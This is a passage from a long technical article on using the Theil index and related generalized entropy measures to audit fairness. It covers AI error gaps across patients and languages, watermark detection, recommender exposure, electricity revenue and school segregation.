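Speicher and colleagues describe their result as a tension between fairness to groups and fairness to individuals. That is accurate under their definitions, but their "individual unfairness" consists entirely of prediction errors. Within-group inequality here is between people the model judged correctly and people it misjudged, rather than between rich and poor people as in income data. If a fairness method raises the total index, the model has made more errors or shifted from false positives to false negatives, and the overall error shares show which.

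The total isn't a pure measure of error either, because better information can raise it. Suppose 900 of 1,000 applicants deserve approval and the classifier can't tell which ones, so it approves everyone. It makes 100 errors, all false positives, and T is 0.031. Now it gains a feature that picks out 180 people, of whom only 89 deserve approval. The most accurate policy is to refuse those 180, which reduces the errors to 98, but 89 of them are now false negatives and T rises to 0.097. Speicher and colleagues make the same point with GE(2), but their printed numbers imply a slightly negative share of false positives. Few people would call the new classifier more unfair because of this rise unless they already thought a wrongful refusal was much worse than a wrongful approval.

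The total also doesn't capture every reason for limiting gaps between groups. Speicher and colleagues accept that such limits "may be justified for legal reasons", or to redress particular social prejudices. The index adds inequality between groups to inequality within them, with equal weight. Someone who thinks that refusing people more often because of their race is a distinct wrong has no reason to accept equal weights, and can reasonably prefer a smaller gap even if the total is somewhat higher.

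The warning still matters where a method closes the gap by treating the better-off group worse, as in the bank's third option, or by moving errors within a group, as C2 does. A check on group gaps alone would miss both problems. The total would reveal them, and comparing each group's false positive and false negative shares before and after the change would also show who was made worse off to narrow the gap.

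## What has the index shown about unequal errors across patients and languages?

Auditors can also apply the index directly to a model's performance, such as its error rate for each language or the quality of its output for each patient. The formula is the same as for incomes, but the result depends heavily on whether the scores measure success or failure.

### Errors or accuracy?

Suppose a model makes errors for 1% of the people in one group and 2% of the people in another group of the same size. The Theil index of the error rates is 0.057. The Theil index of the accuracies, 99% and 98%, is 0.000013, more than 4,000 times smaller, even though the model is the same.

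This happens because T is scale-invariant, so it depends only on the ratio of each group's value to the mean. The error rates are 0.67 and 1.33 times their mean, while the accuracies are 1.005 and 0.995 times theirs. Replacing accuracies with error rates changes the mean but not the spread, so GE(2) is multiplied by exactly (mean accuracy ÷ mean error rate)². With a mean accuracy of 98.5%, that factor is about 4,300. T behaves almost identically when the gaps are small.

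| Error rates of the two groups | T of the error rates | T of the accuracies |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | 0.057 | 0.0017 |
| 1% and 2% | 0.057 | 0.000013 |
| 0.2% and 0.8% | 0.193 | 0.0000045 |

Error rates are the natural input when errors cause the harm, since a patient in the second group is twice as likely to experience one. But T computed from error rates is the same in the first two rows, even though the first model makes ten times as many errors as the second. The third model has lower error rates than the second for both groups and a smaller gap between them, yet its T is more than three times as high. A report should therefore state which input it used, give each group's rate beside the index, and compare models only on the same input.

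In *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation*, Jian, Mou and colleagues (2026) measured how accurately language models reproduce survey answers from 59 countries, and used the coefficient of variation of accuracy to measure inequality. They also report average accuracy, because a uniformly poor model could look equal. The models simulated populations of wealthier countries more accurately, and training that raised accuracy for some groups didn't necessarily make accuracy more even.

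The index also depends on which kind of error is measured. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, tested a model that looks for enlarged hearts in chest X-rays. Its accuracy was 87% for White patients, 83% for Black patients and 86% for Asian patients, and T over these three figures is 0.0002. It found 43%, 60% and 48% of the enlarged hearts in these groups, respectively, which gives a T of 0.010, about fifty times as high. Black patients have the lowest accuracy but the highest share of enlarged hearts found, so which group is worst served depends on the measure.

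### Eighteen models that outline brain tumours

Ruffle, Mohinta and colleagues (2026) applied T itself in *Fairboard*. They ran 18 open-source models that outline brain tumours on MRI scans from 648 patients, and analysed 576 of the patients after excluding those whose reference outlines showed only swelling. For each model, they computed seven inequality indices over the patients' scores, including T, GE(2) and the Gini coefficient. They did this for seven measures of quality and four regions of the tumour, then ranked the models on both performance and equality.

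Better-performing models generally had more equal results, and the same model ranked first for both performance and equality. Three entrants from a 2023 competition and the 2021 winner held the top four places however the researchers weighted performance against equality.

Part of this link is arithmetic, because several of the quality measures, such as the overlap between the model's outline and an expert's, run from 0 to 1. For such scores T can't exceed −ln m, where m is the mean score. A mean of 0.6 allows a T of up to 0.51, while a mean of 0.9 allows at most 0.105, so a good model's scores can't be very unequal. Ruffle and colleagues found the same pattern for the measures of distance between outlines, which have no such ceiling, so arithmetic doesn't explain all of it. Some models may also have trained on scans of the test patients, which would make their scores both higher and more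 even. The researchers didn't adjust for this because their records covered only the 2021 training data.

In *Quantifying Language Disparities in Multilingual Large Language Models*, Hu, Vulić and Korhonen (2025) compared 13 model variants on 11 multilingual datasets and found that models with higher overall performance don't necessarily perform more equally across languages.

Ruffle and colleagues fitted a statistical model that separates variation between patients from variation between the models that outlined the tumours. Patient identity accounted for 31% to 72% of the variance in scores, depending on the region and the measure, and the choice of outlining model for 4% to 22%. Recorded characteristics, including sex, age, diagnosis and type of surgery, explained only 2% to 28%. Scores were worse for patients who had only had a biopsy than for those whose tumours surgeons had fully removed,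 and worse for patients with other tumours than for those with glioblastoma, the most common type in the data. Sex and age had small effects.

This limits what a hospital can learn from T over patients. Some tumours are hard for any model to outline, and experts disagree about the correct outline too, so part of the inequality would remain whichever model the hospital bought. Ruffle and colleagues also needed the regressions to find out which patients the models did badly on. Even the regressions give little information about rarer tumours, because only 55 of the 576 patients had one.

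### Watermarks in eleven languages

A text watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that a language model leaves in its output by favouring certain words or word fragments. A detector scores each text and flags it as machine-written if the score passes a threshold. Nemecek, Zafar and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Cross-Lingual Fairness in Language Model Watermarking*, tested whether watermarking works equally well in eleven languages. They combined six watermarking schemes with three text generators, each in a base version that continues a given sentence and an instruction-tuned version that answers prompts written by native speakers. The study uses the related indices GE(2) and GE(0) instead of T.

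For each combination, the amounts are the detection rates for the eleven languages, and the groups are language families. The detector used a single threshold for all languages, set so that it wrongly flagged at most 1% of unwatermarked text.

With the base generators, four of the six schemes caught more than 93% of watermarked texts on average, and their GE(2) never exceeded 0.003. The other two had problems. One of them, XSIR, was designed to survive translation, but with the generator Qwen it caught 82% of Hindi texts and only 17% of English ones, for a GE(2) of 0.49. An audit that took English as the standard could have missed that English speakers were among the worst served.

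The watermark was present in nearly all these texts, and the shared threshold was the problem. A watermarked text outscored an unwatermarked one 98% of the time on average, and separate thresholds for each language raised average detection from 21.5% to 79.4%. Medical models can show a similar pattern. In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026), a shared threshold for 117 chest X-ray models wrongly flagged healthy patients at significantly different rates across race groups, but the models' ability to rank sick patients above healthy ones didn't differ significantly by race. An index computed after thresholding combines differences caused by the threshold with differences in ranking ability, so auditors should also compare the scores before thresholding.

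Detection was much worse for text from instruction-tuned generators, averaging below 70% in 16 of 18 combinations. The highest GE(2) was 3.79, for XSIR with Qwen, close to the maximum of 5 for eleven languages. In that combination, the detector identified 42% of Hindi texts and at most 2% in any other language.

### Comparing the family share with chance

Among combinations with a GE(2) of at least 0.001, the between-group part made up an average of 89% of GE(2) for the base generators and 88% for the instruction-tuned ones. Most of this share would appear even if language family had no effect on detection, so the high percentages are not strong evidence that detection depends on language family.

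The eleven languages belong to eight families, six of which contain only one language. A single-language family has no inequality within it, so its whole deviation from the mean counts as between-group inequality. Randomly assigning the languages to groups of these sizes gives an expected between-group share of GE(2) of (8 − 1)/(11 − 1), or 70%. The general formula is (groups − 1)/(units − 1), which is large when a few languages are spread across many families.

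Nemecek and colleagues therefore compared the observed share with every possible relabelling. There are 55 ways to choose two languages for the Germanic group and then 84 ways to choose three for the Romance group, for a total of 4,620. For each relabelling, they kept the detection rates fixed, recomputed the between share for every combination and averaged the results. The p-value is the fraction of relabellings whose average share is at least as high as the real one. They ran the same test on text quality, measured by how closely watermarked text resembles unwatermarked text overall.

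| | Combinations | Real between share | Median under relabelling | p-value, corrected for four tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection, base | 6 | 89.4% | 69.8% | 0.009 |
| Detection, instruction-tuned | 18 | 88.1% | 70.0% | 0.033 |
| Text quality, base | 14 | 69.3% | 71.6% | 0.57 |
| Text quality, instruction-tuned | 5 | 90.8% | 68.9% | 0.078 |

Detection gaps follow the family grouping more closely than expected by chance, but text quality gaps don't reliably do so. Without the comparison with chance, the 69% for text quality could have looked like a finding.

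The detection result shows only that languages within the Germanic and Romance groups are more alike than randomly chosen ones, because no other group has several members. This is narrower than the paper's claim that the gaps are "structural to language properties". The test can't show that Turkish behaves like other Turkic languages, for example, because the data include no others. When the researchers kept only the five Germanic and Romance languages, the median between-group share for instruction-tuned generators was 24%, compared with about 25% expected by chance. The data would therefore also fit a simpler explanation, that these five European languages resemble one another.

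Another analysis in the study found that, with the base generators, watermark detection for three of the schemes depended mainly on how reliably the generator stayed in the requested language. Quality tended to suffer more in languages whose sentences the generator splits into more fragments, since a watermark can interfere at each fragment.

The quality results also show that the index can depend heavily on whether it is computed on quality or on quality lost. SynthID and EXPEdit, two schemes designed to leave the distribution of words unchanged on average, damaged text the most with base generators. With the generator Gemma, EXPEdit had an average similarity score of only 0.013 out of 1 and a GE(2) of 0.57. GE(2) is about 0.0001 when computed on the similarity lost instead. EXPEdit ruined the text in every language, and the higher value reflects differences between scores that were all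 close to zero.

### Scores of zero

Performance scores are often exactly zero, for example when a model misses a tumour completely, so analysts who want to use L have to change the data.

Nemecek and colleagues checked their results with GE(0), which is L, after replacing zero detection rates with a tiny positive number. With the Unigram scheme and the base version of Gemma, the detector caught nothing in any language. GE(2) is undefined there because the mean is zero. After the replacement, all eleven languages had the same tiny value, so GE(0) was practically zero, with 100% of it between families. Nemecek and colleagues mark both figures as artefacts. Taken at face value, the near-zero GE(0) would indicate almost perfect equality, even though the detector had failed in every language. It failed because text in the wrong language had pushed up the threshold. After the researchers removed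 that text and reset the threshold, detection rose to 98.7%.

The same problem affects the GE(0) of 3.24 for XSIR with instruction-tuned Qwen, where the detection rates for Dutch and Vietnamese were zero. Replacing those zeros with a number ten times smaller than the one used would raise the GE(0) by about 0.42, so the result depends on the size of the replacement as well as on the detector.

Ruffle and colleagues shifted the lowest score to one millionth for indices that are undefined at zero. T doesn't need this shift. If a model's lowest score is 0, adding a millionth to every score leaves T almost unchanged. But if the lowest score is above zero and the software first subtracts it from every score, T can rise substantially. For example, scores of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 have a T of 0.005, but shifting them to roughly 0, 0.1 and 0.2 raises it to 0.46. The method's description fits either procedure,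 so users of the Fairboard software should check which one it applies.

A third approach is to add a constant. *Differential Privacy for Generalized Entropy Indices of Income Inequality* (2026) adds 1 to every income before computing T and L. One dollar hardly affects T, but L still depends on it, because a person with no income now contributes the logarithm of roughly the mean income in dollars. If the incomes were in thousands of dollars, the same step would give everybody an extra $1,000. It is safer to report the share of zeros separately and use T or GE(2).

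### How sampling noise raises the index

T is never negative, so random differences between groups push it up instead of canceling out. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, simulated 5,000 people in 5 to 150 groups and found that every common summary of group gaps, including generalized entropy, was too high on average. Dividing the same people into more groups increased this upward bias, so errors could look more unequal across languages than across age groups merely because there are more languages.

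They proved that the expected variance of the observed group rates equals the true variance plus the average sampling variance of each group's rate. When the gaps between groups are small, T is about half the variance divided by the square of the mean rate m, so sampling noise raises T by roughly the average sampling variance divided by 2m². In one of their scenarios, a model is correct for 80% of the people in each of 100 groups of 50. The true T is zero, but the expected T is about 0.0025 for the accuracies and 0.04 for the error rates.

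Sampling noise can greatly inflate T when errors are rare. Suppose two groups of 500 people have the same true error rate of 1%. Each group will have about five errors, give or take a few, and this chance variation produces an average T of about 0.06. A model whose true error rate is twice as high for one group has a similar T of 0.057. With 50,000 people in each group, the noise adds only about 0.0005.

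In an extreme case from the watermark data, SynthID with the base version of the generator Mistral missed two of 5,500 texts, one in Chinese and one in Turkish. T is ln(11/2), or 1.70, over the eleven miss rates but 0.0000003 over the detection rates. Sampling noise doesn't explain the large gaps in detection between languages, though. Unigram with instruction-tuned Gemma detected only 3.7% of texts, and with 500 texts per language, noise alone would give a GE(2) of about 0.026, but the observed value is 0.226.

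The error is in the opposite direction when the index covers individual amounts that are known exactly. In *Closed-form formulas for the biases of the Theil and Atkinson index estimators*, Vila and Saulo (2025) proved that T and L are too low on average in samples from the gamma distribution, a common model of skewed quantities such as incomes, and derived corrections. For a gamma distribution with a true T of 0.298, a sample of 10 people gives about 0.265 on average and a sample of 20 about 0.281. The correction is small for samples of hundreds, such as the patients in the brain-tumour study.

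### Confidence intervals and tests

For individual amounts, a standard error is easy to obtain. Wang and colleagues write T as a function of two averages, the mean of x and the mean of x ln x:

T = (mean of x ln x)/(mean of x) − ln(mean of x)

Standard formulas for functions of averages then give a confidence interval in large samples.

Confidence intervals for gaps between groups need more care. A popular method is the bootstrap, in which the analyst draws many new samples from the data with replacement, recomputes the measure each time and keeps the middle 95% of the results. Lum and colleagues found that such intervals for the variance between groups never contained the true value when all groups were equally well served, and contained it only 10% to 15% of the time when they weren't. Resampling adds noise to the noise already in the data. After the researchers subtracted both, the intervals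 contained the true value 93% to nearly 100% of the time.

A further test compared how often a classifier trained on the Adult income data recognised high earners of different races and ages. For both race and age, the uncorrected intervals indicated a definite gap, but the corrected ones included zero. Some groups were tiny, with the oldest making up 0.1% of the test data. The correction applies to the variance, so anyone who reports the Theil index, T, would need to adapt it. The between-group part of T weights groups by size, which keeps the smallest groups from dominating the noise.

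An interval that excludes zero therefore proves little about T. A better test is to shuffle the group labels among the people many times and see how often the between-group part is as large as the real one. The 4,620 relabellings apply the same test to languages instead of people. They don't test whether each language's rate is reliable, but consistency across models can help show that. In *DEPART* (2026), the languages ranked similarly across many models, and the models did better in languages with more text on the web, so the gaps between languages were too consistent to be sampling noise.

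Audits that test many groups will also find some gaps by chance. *meval* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2025) is software for medical imaging that corrects for the number of comparisons and handles groups with different sizes and base rates.

Small samples can also make a verdict depend on details unrelated to fairness, such as a model's numerical precision. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) reports audits of the same models run at different precisions. One comparison of races used groups of only 43 and 31 hospital stays. Of the 17 pass-or-fail verdicts whose confidence interval contained the pass mark, 6 changed with the precision. None of the 43 verdicts whose interval excluded the pass mark changed.

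## How is the index used when a system hands out benefits?

The Theil index needs no benefit function when the amounts are already real quantities, such as the attention a shopping site sends to each seller or the revenue an electricity market pays each generator. The analyst still has to choose the unit and decide whether equal amounts would be fair.

### From ranked lists to exposure

Recommender systems, which suggest products, films or songs, show each user a ranked list, and people look mostly at the top of it. An item's exposure is the share of users' attention it receives, which researchers usually estimate from its positions in the lists. Li, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Unpacking Provider Exposure Unfairness*, use a common formula:

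weight of rank r = 1/log₂(r + 1)

First place in a list has a weight of 1, second place 0.631, third 0.5, fourth 0.431 and twentieth 0.228. Li and colleagues add up each item's weights over all users' lists. Then, for each provider (the company that supplies the items), they average these totals over its whole catalogue, including items that no user saw. The index is calculated from these averages. The weights are an assumption about how people read lists, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that actual attention may differ.

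A total index of zero may be impossible here. If ten users each see five items from a catalogue of 100, at least half the items get no exposure, so T over the items is at least ln 2, or 0.69, whatever the system recommends. *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (Rampisela, 2025) treats unreachable best scores as a general weakness of fairness measures for recommender systems.

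### Four sellers, one ranking

Suppose four sellers have one item each. A and B are established, C and D are new, and every user sees the items in the order A, B, C, D. Exposure per user is 1, 0.631, 0.5 and 0.431, with a mean of 0.640. T is 0.055. The established sellers average 0.815 and the new ones 0.465, so the between-group part of T is 0.038 and the within-group part is 0.017.

The site could instead rotate the items so that each one holds every position equally often. Everyone's exposure would be 0.640 and T would be zero.

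Whether that is fairer depends on what the sellers deserve. Rotation shows D first as often as A, even if far fewer people want D's item. Biega, Gummadi and Weikum (2018), in *Equity of Attention*, argue that attention should be proportional to relevance, meaning how well an item suits the search. Li and colleagues show how to build this into the index: divide each provider's exposure by a target, such as its relevance, and compute the index on the ratios. If the relevance scores are 0.8, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, the result is:

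| | A | B | C | D | T | Between | Within |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed order, exposure | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.055 | 0.038 | 0.017 |
| Rotation, exposure | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed order, exposure ÷ relevance | 1.25 | 1.26 | 1.25 | 1.44 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Rotation, exposure ÷ relevance | 0.80 | 1.28 | 1.60 | 2.13 | 0.057 | 0.041 | 0.016 |

After the adjustment, the fixed order is almost perfectly equal, and rotation is as unequal as the fixed order was before. The gap between the groups also changes direction, because rotation gives the new sellers more exposure than their relevance justifies.

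The fixed order does well here only because I picked relevance scores that fall about as fast as the position weights do. If the scores were 0.80, 0.79, 0.78 and 0.77, T for the fixed order would still be 0.051 after the adjustment, since A would get more than twice D's exposure for being slightly more relevant. *What's in a Query* (2025) points out that attention and relevance usually fall with rank at quite different rates, so a single ranking can rarely match the two. Like Biega and colleagues, it therefore compares attention and relevance accumulated over many rankings. A site can then show A first to some users and D first to others, in whatever mixture best matches total attention to total relevance.

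The divisor is open to dispute too. Relevance scores usually come from past behaviour, and *A Fairness-aware Hybrid Recommender System* (Farnadi, Kouki and colleagues, 2018) describes the resulting feedback loop, in which users can't give an opinion on items they were never shown. A new seller may have a low relevance score for this reason, and dividing by that score would make its low exposure look deserved. It seems sensible to report the index with and without dividing by relevance, and to state where the relevance scores come from.

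### Eight methods for spreading exposure

Li and colleagues tested eight methods meant to share exposure more fairly among providers. Four change how the recommender learns (SDRO, IPS, FOCF and FairDual), and four reorder its finished lists (FairRec, CPFair, PMMF and ElasticRank). The team applied each method to two ordinary recommenders. LightGCN works from a network of users and items, and SASRec works from the order of each user's past choices. They used three datasets. Steam has 1,196 computer games from 42 publishers, the Amazon data have 13,912 video-game products from 159 brands, and BeerAdvocate has 18,678 beers from 637 breweries.

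A method can always equalise exposure by recommending things nobody wants. They therefore tuned every method to keep about 90% of the original recommender's accuracy on validation data, and averaged the results over five runs with lists of 20 items. These are the values of T:

| Data | Recommender | No fairness method | Lowest T with a fairness method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam | LightGCN | 1.745 | 0.541 (CPFair) |
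| Steam | SASRec | 1.533 | 0.587 (PMMF) |
| Amazon | LightGCN | 2.430 | 0.259 (PMMF) |
| Amazon | SASRec | 0.350 | 0.181 (ElasticRank) |
| BeerAdvocate | LightGCN | 3.323 | 1.874 (SDRO) |
| BeerAdvocate | SASRec | 1.228 | 0.894 (ElasticRank) |

The Theil index would be 1.745 if about 17% of the publishers shared all the exposure equally and the rest had none. The 3.323 on BeerAdvocate corresponds to under 4% of the breweries doing so.

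On the Amazon data, the choice of recommender affected T more than most of the fairness methods did. Plain SASRec had a T of 0.350, lower than seven of the eight methods achieved with LightGCN, and it was nearly three times as accurate. With SASRec, FOCF and FairDual increased inequality, more than doubling T on the Amazon data and raising it from 1.228 to 2.143 and 2.567, respectively, on BeerAdvocate. On Steam, where both had lowered T, the researchers also reduced the accuracy target from 90% to 80%, and the lowest T for LightGCN fell from 0.541 to 0.283.

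All these figures use equal exposure per catalogue item as the standard. This adjusts what a brewery deserves for the size of its catalogue, but not for how much people like its beers. A brewery with 100 beers needs ten times the exposure of one with 10 to count as its equal. The researchers also merged all providers with fewer than 10 items into one artificial provider, which on BeerAdvocate replaced 614 breweries, about half of the total. The results therefore don't show inequality among the smallest producers, whom such methods are often supposed to help.

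### Does the parameter change which method looks fairest?

It can. With SASRec on BeerAdvocate, the winner depends on a, the parameter of the generalized entropy family:

| Index | No fairness method | FairRec | ElasticRank |
|---|---|---|---|
| GE(0), or L | 2.094 | **0.893** | 1.222 |
| GE(0.5) | 1.163 | **0.822** | 0.885 |
| GE(1), or T | 1.228 | 0.933 | **0.894** |
| GE(2) | 2.647 | 1.952 | **1.561** |

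FairRec does better at the bottom of the distribution and ElasticRank does better at the top. Li and colleagues conclude that a platform should pick ElasticRank if it is worried about a few dominant breweries and FairRec if it is worried about neglected ones. That seems right to me, and it is a better use of the parameter than treating one value as standard.

Their other reversals are less convincing. With SASRec on Steam, 12 of the 28 pairs of fairness methods swap places between a = 0 and a = 2. Seven of these swaps recurred in all five runs, four in four runs and one in a single run. The eight methods have the same order under T and GE(2), so all 12 swaps depend on the ranking at a = 0.

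At that value the researchers faced the same problem with zeros as the watermark study, so they added one trillionth of the mean to every provider's exposure. Each provider with no exposure then contributes 27.6 divided by the number of providers to GE(0). In one run without any fairness method, 23 of the 42 Steam publishers had no exposure, and they account for 15.1 of the total of 15.4. Adding one millionth of the mean instead reduces the total to 7.9, although the recommendations are the same. The choice of constant also changes which method has the lower inequality. FOCF, which gave every publisher some exposure, scores 1.77 with either constant, while PMMF scores 1.96 with the smaller one and 1.30 with the larger one.

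GE(0) is therefore mostly a count of ignored providers, multiplied by an arbitrary number. Li and colleagues recommend publishing both the count and the constant.

### How much of the inequality lies within provider groups?

Li and colleagues divided the providers into thirds in two ways, by catalogue size and by their items' average number of past interactions. When they grouped by catalogue size, most of the inequality was within groups in most settings, especially on Steam and BeerAdvocate. The share between groups was often much larger when they grouped by past interactions, especially on Steam. This suggests that exposure on Steam follows existing popularity more than catalogue size.

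The popularity result is the more informative of the two, because assigning publishers or breweries to three groups at random would give an expected between-group share of GE(2) of only about 5% for 42 publishers and 0.3% for 637 breweries.

Splitting the index into within-group and between-group parts can also distinguish methods with similar totals. On the Amazon data with LightGCN, CPFair had a GE(0) of 0.347 and PMMF had 0.305. With providers grouped by catalogue size, CPFair's inequality was mainly within groups, while PMMF's was split more evenly within and between groups. A platform that wanted to close the gap between small and large catalogues would have more left to do with PMMF, despite its lower total.

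### Recommendation quality for users

The index can also be applied to the people who receive recommendations. In their survey *Consumer-side Fairness in Recommender Systems*, Vassøy and Langseth (2023) define the generalized entropy index over how useful the recommendations are to each user or group, with T as the case a = 1. Farnadi and colleagues used T and GE(2) this way early on. They worked with film ratings in five genres that men and women rate differently, and added rules to their recommender that pushed the predicted ratings of each film and genre towards the same level for both sexes.

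Exposure is scarce, so a seller can only move up a list if another moves down. But the quality of one user's list can improve without making anyone else's worse, so lowering the index by making good lists worse helps nobody.

In *Stairway to Fairness*, Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2025) compared inequality among groups with inequality among individuals. They asked four language models to recommend ten films, jobs or musicians to each user, and scored how high the suitable items ranked. They measured inequality with the Atkinson index, which can be converted into generalized entropy. For films, the best model had an index of 0.015 across twelve groups formed by sex, age and employment, but 0.636 across the 620 individual users. They concluded that group measures often hide unfairness among individuals.

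The individual figure needs careful interpretation, though. This model suggested at least one suitable film to only 37.7% of users, so the other 62.3% scored zero. That alone would put T at 0.98 or more. Many of the zeros may arise only because it is hard to guess which film somebody will like next, and the index does not show whether a better system could have avoided them.

### Electricity revenue and network capacity

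*A Fair, Flexible, Zero-Waste Digital Electricity Market* (Sweeney, 2025), a thesis from Imperial College London, applies T to money in a simulation of two ways to pay 21 electricity generators. Under locational marginal pricing, the price at each place follows the cost of supplying one more unit of electricity there, and it can shoot up when supply is short. The proposed alternative reimburses generators for fuel and shares out other payments according to how much each one contributes to meeting demand.

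The Theil index of annual net revenue per gigawatt of capacity was 1.030 under locational pricing and 0.099 under the first version of the new design. The index would be about 1.030 if seven or eight of the 21 generators shared all the revenue equally, and about 0.099 if 19 of them did.

Much of this difference comes from tying payments closely to costs. For the middle half of generators, revenue under the new design was between 1.00 and 1.08 times their modelled annual cost. Under locational pricing, the average ratio was 7.5, and 19% of generators recovered their investment within a year. Median payback lengthened from 8 to 20 years, so the more equal market was also much less profitable for generators. T doesn't reflect this because it is scale-invariant. Sweeney's calculation also leaves out values that aren't positive, so generators with no net revenue would drop out of the index instead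 of raising it.

Sweeney's idea of fairness is that pay should match contribution, which is a different standard from equal revenue per gigawatt. Two generators of the same size may contribute very different amounts if one is behind a congested line. The thesis therefore reports T alongside a score for how well revenue tracks contribution. Dividing each generator's revenue by its contribution before computing T would combine the two measures, as in the example of the four sellers.

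Local network operators face the same choice when their networks can't carry all the solar power that households want to export. In *Fairness for distribution network operations and planning*, de Carvalho, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain that homes far from the substation tend to lose out, and distinguish equal shares from shares proportional to demand or installed capacity. Suppose two homes produce 4 and 8 kilowatts and the network can take 8. If each may export 4 kilowatts, T over the kilowatts exported is zero, but the first home exports all its power and the second exports half, so T over those fractions is 0.057. If each may export two thirds of its output, T is 0.057 over the kilowatts and zero over the fractions.

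For household energy use, *Energy Justice and Equity* (2023) includes both T and L among its measures. Here it makes sense to divide each home's consumption by its need, since a home with electric heating or medical equipment can't cut its use as easily as one without. The network review by de Carvalho and colleagues instead lists the Gini coefficient and Jain's index. Jain's index equals 1/(1 + 2 × GE(2)), so a value of 0.83, for example, converts to a GE(2) of about 0.10.

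## How is Theil's approach used for segregation and in other fields?

T compares amounts, such as incomes, with their mean. Ethnic group is a category and has no mean, so T doesn't directly measure how evenly schools or neighbourhoods mix people from different groups. Theil developed another index for that purpose, which researchers call the information theory index, or H. It also comes from entropy, but has a different formula and range.

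The names for T and H cause confusion. *Unified framework for measuring segregation* (Happenhofer, Loomba and colleagues, 2026) calls H "the Theil index". *The Quantum Theil Index* (Simmons, Coon and Datta, 2018) defines T and then lists racial segregation among the things T has been used to measure. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Housing Patterns and the Multi-Group Entropy Index* uses the clearer name "Theil's H".

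### H for two schools

H is the relative drop in average entropy from the whole population to its units:

H = (E − Ē)/E

Here E is the entropy of the population's mix of groups, and Ē is the average entropy of the mixes within units such as schools, districts or neighbourhoods, weighted by unit size.

Suppose two schools have 100 students each. One has 80 Black and 20 White students, and the other has 20 Black and 80 White students. The combined population is 50/50, so its entropy E is 1, measured in yes/no questions. Each school has an entropy of 0.722, so the average Ē is also 0.722, and H is (1 − 0.722)/1 = 0.278. Knowing which school a student attends therefore removes about 28% of the uncertainty about the student's race.

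H is 0 when every school has the same mix as the population, and 1 when every school contains only one group. The base of the logarithm cancels out, and H is undefined if the whole population belongs to one group.

One can derive H from T, although their formulas differ. If each Black student is assigned 1 and each White student 0, T over all 200 students is −ln 0.5 = 0.693, as it is for a benefit of 0 or 1. The school means are 0.8 and 0.2, so the between-school part is 0.193, or 28% of the total. Assigning the 1s to the White students instead gives the same result. For any number of groups, H is the average of the groups' between-school parts of T divided by the average of their totals, with both averages weighted by group size. If the characteristic is itself an amount, such as family income, the between-school part of T or L measures segregation directly.

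### From Chicago to 2,393 school districts

Theil and Finizza introduced H in *A note on the measurement of racial integration of schools* (1971), which studied public schools in Chicago. Zoloth (1974), in *An Investigation of Alternative Measures of School Segregation*, explains their method, in which a school's "racial entropy" is the entropy of its racial mix. She computed H for 2,393 US school districts, using enrolment data from autumn 1972.

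About two thirds of the districts had an H below 0.1, both in the South and elsewhere. But outside the South, 53% of minority students were in districts with an H of at least 0.4, compared with 27% in the South, because the large northern and western cities were highly segregated.

Zoloth compared H with the dissimilarity index, the most popular measure of segregation. Dissimilarity is the share of one group's members who would have to change schools to give every school the same mix. It is easier to explain than H, but it misses some changes. Take four schools of equal size in a 50/50 population:

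| Minority share in each school | Dissimilarity | H |
|---|---|---|
| 80%, 80%, 20%, 20% | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| 100%, 60%, 40%, 0% | 0.60 | 0.51 |

Moving minority students between two schools that both have above-average shares of minority students doesn't affect dissimilarity, but H rises when one of those schools becomes entirely minority. Zoloth also argued that desegregation gets harder as it proceeds, so an index used to reward districts should give more credit for the early steps in highly segregated ones. H does this, whereas dissimilarity gives the same credit throughout.

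H can also be split by district. Suppose the 100% and 60% schools form one district and the 40% and 0% schools form another. The districts' mixes are 80/20 and 20/80, so H between districts is 0.28. The remaining 0.24 lies within them. Perfect mixing inside each district would therefore remove only 46% of the segregation. Removing the rest would require students to cross district lines.

In 2002, the sociologists Sean Reardon and Glenn Firebaugh compared six segregation indices that can handle more than two groups. According to the summary of *Measures of Multigroup Segregation*, H was the only one that satisfied the transfer principle with several groups, so they recommended it for measuring how evenly groups are spread. The U.S. Census Bureau uses the multigroup version of H to measure housing patterns in 1980, 1990 and 2000.

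### Does H measure segregation or diversity?

Roberto (2016) argues in *The Divergence Index* that H measures how homogeneous places are relative to the whole population, not how segregated they are. Her example is a university where 75% of the students are women but 75% of the engineering students are men. The two mixes have the same entropy, so engineering's own H is 0, even though men are heavily over-represented there.

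Her alternative, the divergence index, compares the proportions themselves. For one unit it is

Σ p ln(p/q)

where p is a group's share of the unit, q is its share of the population, and the sum is over groups. The index for the whole population is the average over units, weighted by size. T is a divergence of the same kind.

Suppose engineers make up a fifth of the university's students. The other majors must then be 87.5% women. In yes/no questions:

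| | Engineering | Other majors | University |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of women | 25% | 87.5% | 75% |
| Entropy | 0.811 | 0.544 | 0.811 |
| Contribution to H | 0 | 0.264 | 0.264 |
| Contribution to divergence index | 0.158 | 0.056 | 0.214 |

H attributes all of the segregation to the other majors, while the divergence index attributes 74% of it to engineering.

Roberto found the same reversal in Detroit, using data on Black and White residents from the 2010 census. White people made up 75% of these residents in the metropolitan area, 9% in the city and 88% in the suburbs. With either index, 63% of the area's total came from the difference between the city and the suburbs. With H, the city contributed 13 of those 63 percentage points and the suburbs 50. With the divergence index, the city contributed 50 and the suburbs 14 (rounded).

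This is a strong objection to reading H place by place, but a weaker one to using H as a total. If everyone belongs to exactly one unit, the divergence index for the whole population equals E − Ē, so H is that index divided by E. For the Detroit area, 0.48 divided by 0.81 gives 0.59. A total H of zero therefore does mean that every unit has the same mix. Among the 100 largest US cities, Roberto found that the two indices' city totals across census tracts had correlations of 0.94 to 0.98, while their values for individual tracts had average correlations of 0.10 to 0.39. Analysts who want to keep H can compute each place's contribution with the divergence formula and divide by E.

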